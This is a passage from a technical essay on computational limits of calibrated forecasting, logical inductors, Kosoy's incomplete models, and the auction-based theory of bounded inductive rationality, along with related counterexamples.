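Hazan and Kakade's *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (2012) shows why this is probably slow. It uses a version of Kakade and Foster's repeated game to turn any such fast forecaster into a fast way of finding a Nash equilibrium. The forecaster announces probabilities for two players' moves, the players give nearly best replies to those probabilities, and the forecaster sees these replies as the outcome.

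In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If the forecast gives the first player a 70% chance of showing heads, the second shows tails, and if the forecast is that the second will show tails, the first shows tails too. Only the equilibrium forecast, half heads and half tails for each player, is consistent with the replies. A weakly calibrated forecaster must eventually make forecasts that nearly match the replies they cause, so a forecast from a randomly chosen round is probably close to an equilibrium. Hazan and Kakade average each player's best reply over nearby forecasts, because replies that jump as the forecast changes would defeat a weakly calibrated forecaster.

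If such a forecaster could reach good precision in total time polynomial in the number of outcomes and the precision, randomized programs could solve every problem in the class PPAD in polynomial time. PPAD contains the problems that reduce to finding an equilibrium in a two-player game, and few experts believe fast programs exist for all of them.

Foster and Hart's 2021 work on *forecast hedging* states the trade-off in general terms. In each round, Forecaster chooses a forecast that keeps the track record from getting worse on average, and can find one using either a minimax theorem or a fixed-point theorem. The minimax theorem gives random forecasts, which are calibrated in the ordinary sense as long as Reality doesn't see the draw before choosing the outcome. The fixed-point theorem, the kind of tool logical induction uses, gives deterministic forecasts that Reality may see in advance,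 but they are calibrated only in the smoothed sense.

None of these hardness results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026. Hazan and Kakade assume that PPAD has no fast randomized algorithms, and Fortnow and Vohra assume for their factoring test that factoring can't be done in polynomial time. The new 3-SAT algorithms take less than exponential time but more than polynomial time, so they contradict neither assumption.

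### Why the market must compute more than its traders

No market that runs in polynomial time is a logical inductor. An efficient trader can exploit any such market by betting on the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.50". The trader computes the price beforehand, buys one share if it is below 0.50 and sells one otherwise, and gains at least 50 cents either way. This satisfies the rule that trades must be continuous, because the trader has already done the calculation and its formula for the day is just the number 1 or −1. It exploits the market by repeating this each time the previous bet has paid off.

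Sam Eisenstat asked whether the average of two logical inductors' prices is always a logical inductor. The post *the set of logical inductors is not convex* gives a counterexample using sentences of the same kind, each of which states that the first market's price for it is below 0.50. The first market's prices for these sentences tend to 0.50, just as the prices in the earlier example tended to the threshold of 0.80.

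The second market comes from the same algorithm with slower traders, who have time to compute the first market's prices. It therefore prices the true sentences near 1 and the false ones near 0. The average of the two markets' prices is near 0.75 for true sentences and 0.25 for false ones. A trader who buys when this average is high and sells when it is low gains about 25 cents a share, without computing anything difficult.

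A logical inductor must be slower than its traders, and the 2016 algorithm is much slower because it relies on exhaustive searches. If the day's strategy involves 20 sentences and MarketMaker tries prices in steps of 0.01, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible price lists. Budgeter has to check combinations of true and false, and there are about 10³⁰ of these for 100 unrelated sentences. A trader's formulas can describe complicated continuous functions, so Hazan and Kakade's result gives little hope of a fast method that always finds the prices.

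### Forecasting with partial knowledge

Kosoy's 2017 paper keeps the betting idea but applies it to observations rather than logic. Suppose a forecaster sees a sequence of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before it, while the others follow no rule the forecaster could learn. A Bayesian's list of complete hypotheses may not include the right one, since each hypothesis must also assign probabilities to the unpredictable bits. The forecaster should still learn this repetition rule.

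An *incomplete model* expresses such partial knowledge as a set of probability distributions that includes every mixture of its members. Here the set contains all distributions under which the repetition is certain. Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability one, to every model on the list that contains the true distribution. This holds even if the source chooses its distribution within the model adversarially, in response to the forecasts.

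The proof assigns gamblers to each model. Suppose each of three outcomes has a probability of at least 0.10 under a model, as for a noisy sensor that sometimes reports at random. If the forecaster gives the first outcome a probability of 0.02, a gambler buys a share in it for 2 cents and gains at least 8 cents on average, whichever distribution in the model is correct. A theorem of geometry guarantees that such a bet exists whenever the forecast lies outside the model. To limit losses, the gambler makes a new bet only when its best and worst possible totals from earlier bets differ by at most a dollar. If the forecasts stayed away from the model, this gambler would almost surely become infinitely rich.

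The forecaster prevents that by setting prices against all the gamblers at once. Its forecast is a probability distribution over the whole infinite future. By a relative of Kakutani's theorem, there is always a distribution at which the merged gambler cannot gain, much as in the later proofs of Levin's theorem. Kosoy notes that defensive forecasting contains similar ideas in a somewhat simpler setting and identifies the theorem that corresponds to the paper's main result, so the two lines of work were connected in print by 2017. The paper does not consider computing time or prove a rate of convergence.

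### An auction for decisions

Vovk's example of a decision maker with perfect forecasts and bad decisions showed that passing a betting test does not guarantee good decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) changes the test to cover decisions. An agent faces a sequence of choices. Each time, it picks an option, announces an estimate of the reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent is tested against *hypotheses*, which are efficient programs that recommend an option and promise a reward for it.

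The criterion has two parts. First, the agent's average estimate must not exceed its average reward in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis infinitely often promises more than the agent's estimate, the agent must have tried the hypothesis's recommendations, and the running total of rewards minus promises on those trials must fall without limit.

Vovk's decision maker, who always chooses 0, the worse option, fails this criterion. Suppose choosing 0 earns a reward of 0.5 and choosing 1 earns a reward of 1. A hypothesis that recommends 1 and promises a reward of 1 is right every time the agent tries it, so the agent cannot reject it forever. The agent's estimate must therefore rise to 1, and since the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must rise to 1 as well.

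The construction is an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the option and keeps the reward, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate. Each hypothesis also receives an allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) in round n for hypothesis i. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, so it can eventually bid again however much it has lost, whereas Ville's gamblers have only their starting capital. No hypothesis ever goes into debt, so the agent's overestimates cannot add up to more than the total allowance. With the example allowance, that total is at most about 12.3 over the first 1,000 rounds, or 0.012 a round, which gives a rate for the half of the criterion that limits overestimation.

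The auction needs no fixed point and little extra computation. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the agent's running time need only exceed that of the hypotheses by a factor that grows as slowly as one likes. It does have to be longer, because otherwise a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, always recommend a different option and predict the maximum reward for it, and the agent would never test that prediction. This efficiency comes with a loss of coherence, since the criterion does not require the estimates for related options to be consistent with one another. Whether a stronger version could require this is an open question.

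The theory also uses von Mises's idea of randomness directly. Suppose one option pays the value of a distant binary digit of pi and another pays 0.60 for certain. The agent should learn to take the 0.60. Oesterheld and colleagues call a series of payoffs random with mean 1/2 if its average tends to 1/2 on every infinite set of rounds that a program can select within a time limit, using the information available at that moment. This is Church's definition with a time limit added. They prove that an agent who always has such an option earns at least 1/2 on average. A program can compute which rounds the agent uses to test a hypothesis, so the payoffs cannot be systematically worse in those rounds.

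A second version of the theorem replaces selection rules with martingales, as Ville and Schnorr did. If the agent earned less than 1/2 on average despite such an option, a gambler could get rich by staking a small fixed fraction of its money on a payoff of 0 in each test round. The weaker requirement, based on selection rules, is already enough because the slow drift in Ville's counterexample affects a gambler's capital but not an agent's long-run average reward.

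Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two agents of this kind, playing a game against each other, can settle on any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself alone, including cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For each pattern, the theorem shows only that some agents settle on it, and others may settle on mutual defection.

### Perfect prices that fail the test

A logical inductor's prices converge, and their limits are coherent. Appel proved in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* that a market quoting these limits from the first day would not be a logical inductor.

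Suppose the axioms imply nothing about an infinite sequence of bits. For each m, exactly one of the 2ᵐ sentences of the form "the first m bits are ..." is true. If the prices never change, they must be coherent, or a trader could make the same sure profit every day. The 2ᵐ prices therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is no more than 1/2ᵐ.

A trader goes through these sentences in order, each day selling what it holds and spending one dollar on the next sentence. Because the prices are constant, it recovers its dollar each time and can never lose more than one dollar. At the cheapest sentence with m = 20, its dollar buys at least 1,048,576 shares, and some plausible world makes that sentence true. Its possible net worth has no upper limit, so it exploits the market. In a real logical inductor, this trader must either lose money on its resales or never find shares that are cheap enough.

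The result looks less damaging next to Ville's game, where Skeptic's capital counts only what bets have paid. The trader here never collects anything. It owns a lottery ticket for one day at a time, and the criterion values the ticket as if it had won because no proof has ruled that out. Valuing bets this way also lets a trader with unlimited stakes exploit correct prices that approach certainty very quickly.

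Appel considered two ways to weaken the criterion. One would count a trader's gains only if they are unlimited in a set of worlds with positive probability. The other would require the trader's net worth in some world to tend to infinity. This trader would not meet that requirement, because it is down a dollar on most days and far ahead on only a few.

A reply to the post argues that the second change would not help. A trader can look for sentences A, B, C and so on such that "A", "A and B", "A and B and C" cost at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It spends 50 cents on the first, 25 cents on the second, 12.5 cents on the third, and never sells. This buys at least one share of each for no more than a dollar in total, and if all the sentences are true, the total value of the shares keeps rising. Shafer and Vovk used a similar device when they split Skeptic's capital among copies that stop at ever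 higher targets. The reply is a sketch and does not explain how to make the trades continuous.

According to another online comment, unpublished work, mostly by Eisenstat, found a weaker criterion that constant prices can satisfy. The commenter recalled a theorem that if a rule for turning deductive processes into prices satisfies the weaker criterion for every deductive process, it also satisfies the original one, possibly under further technical conditions. The two criteria would then differ only for markets built for one particular deductive process, with its theorems known in advance.
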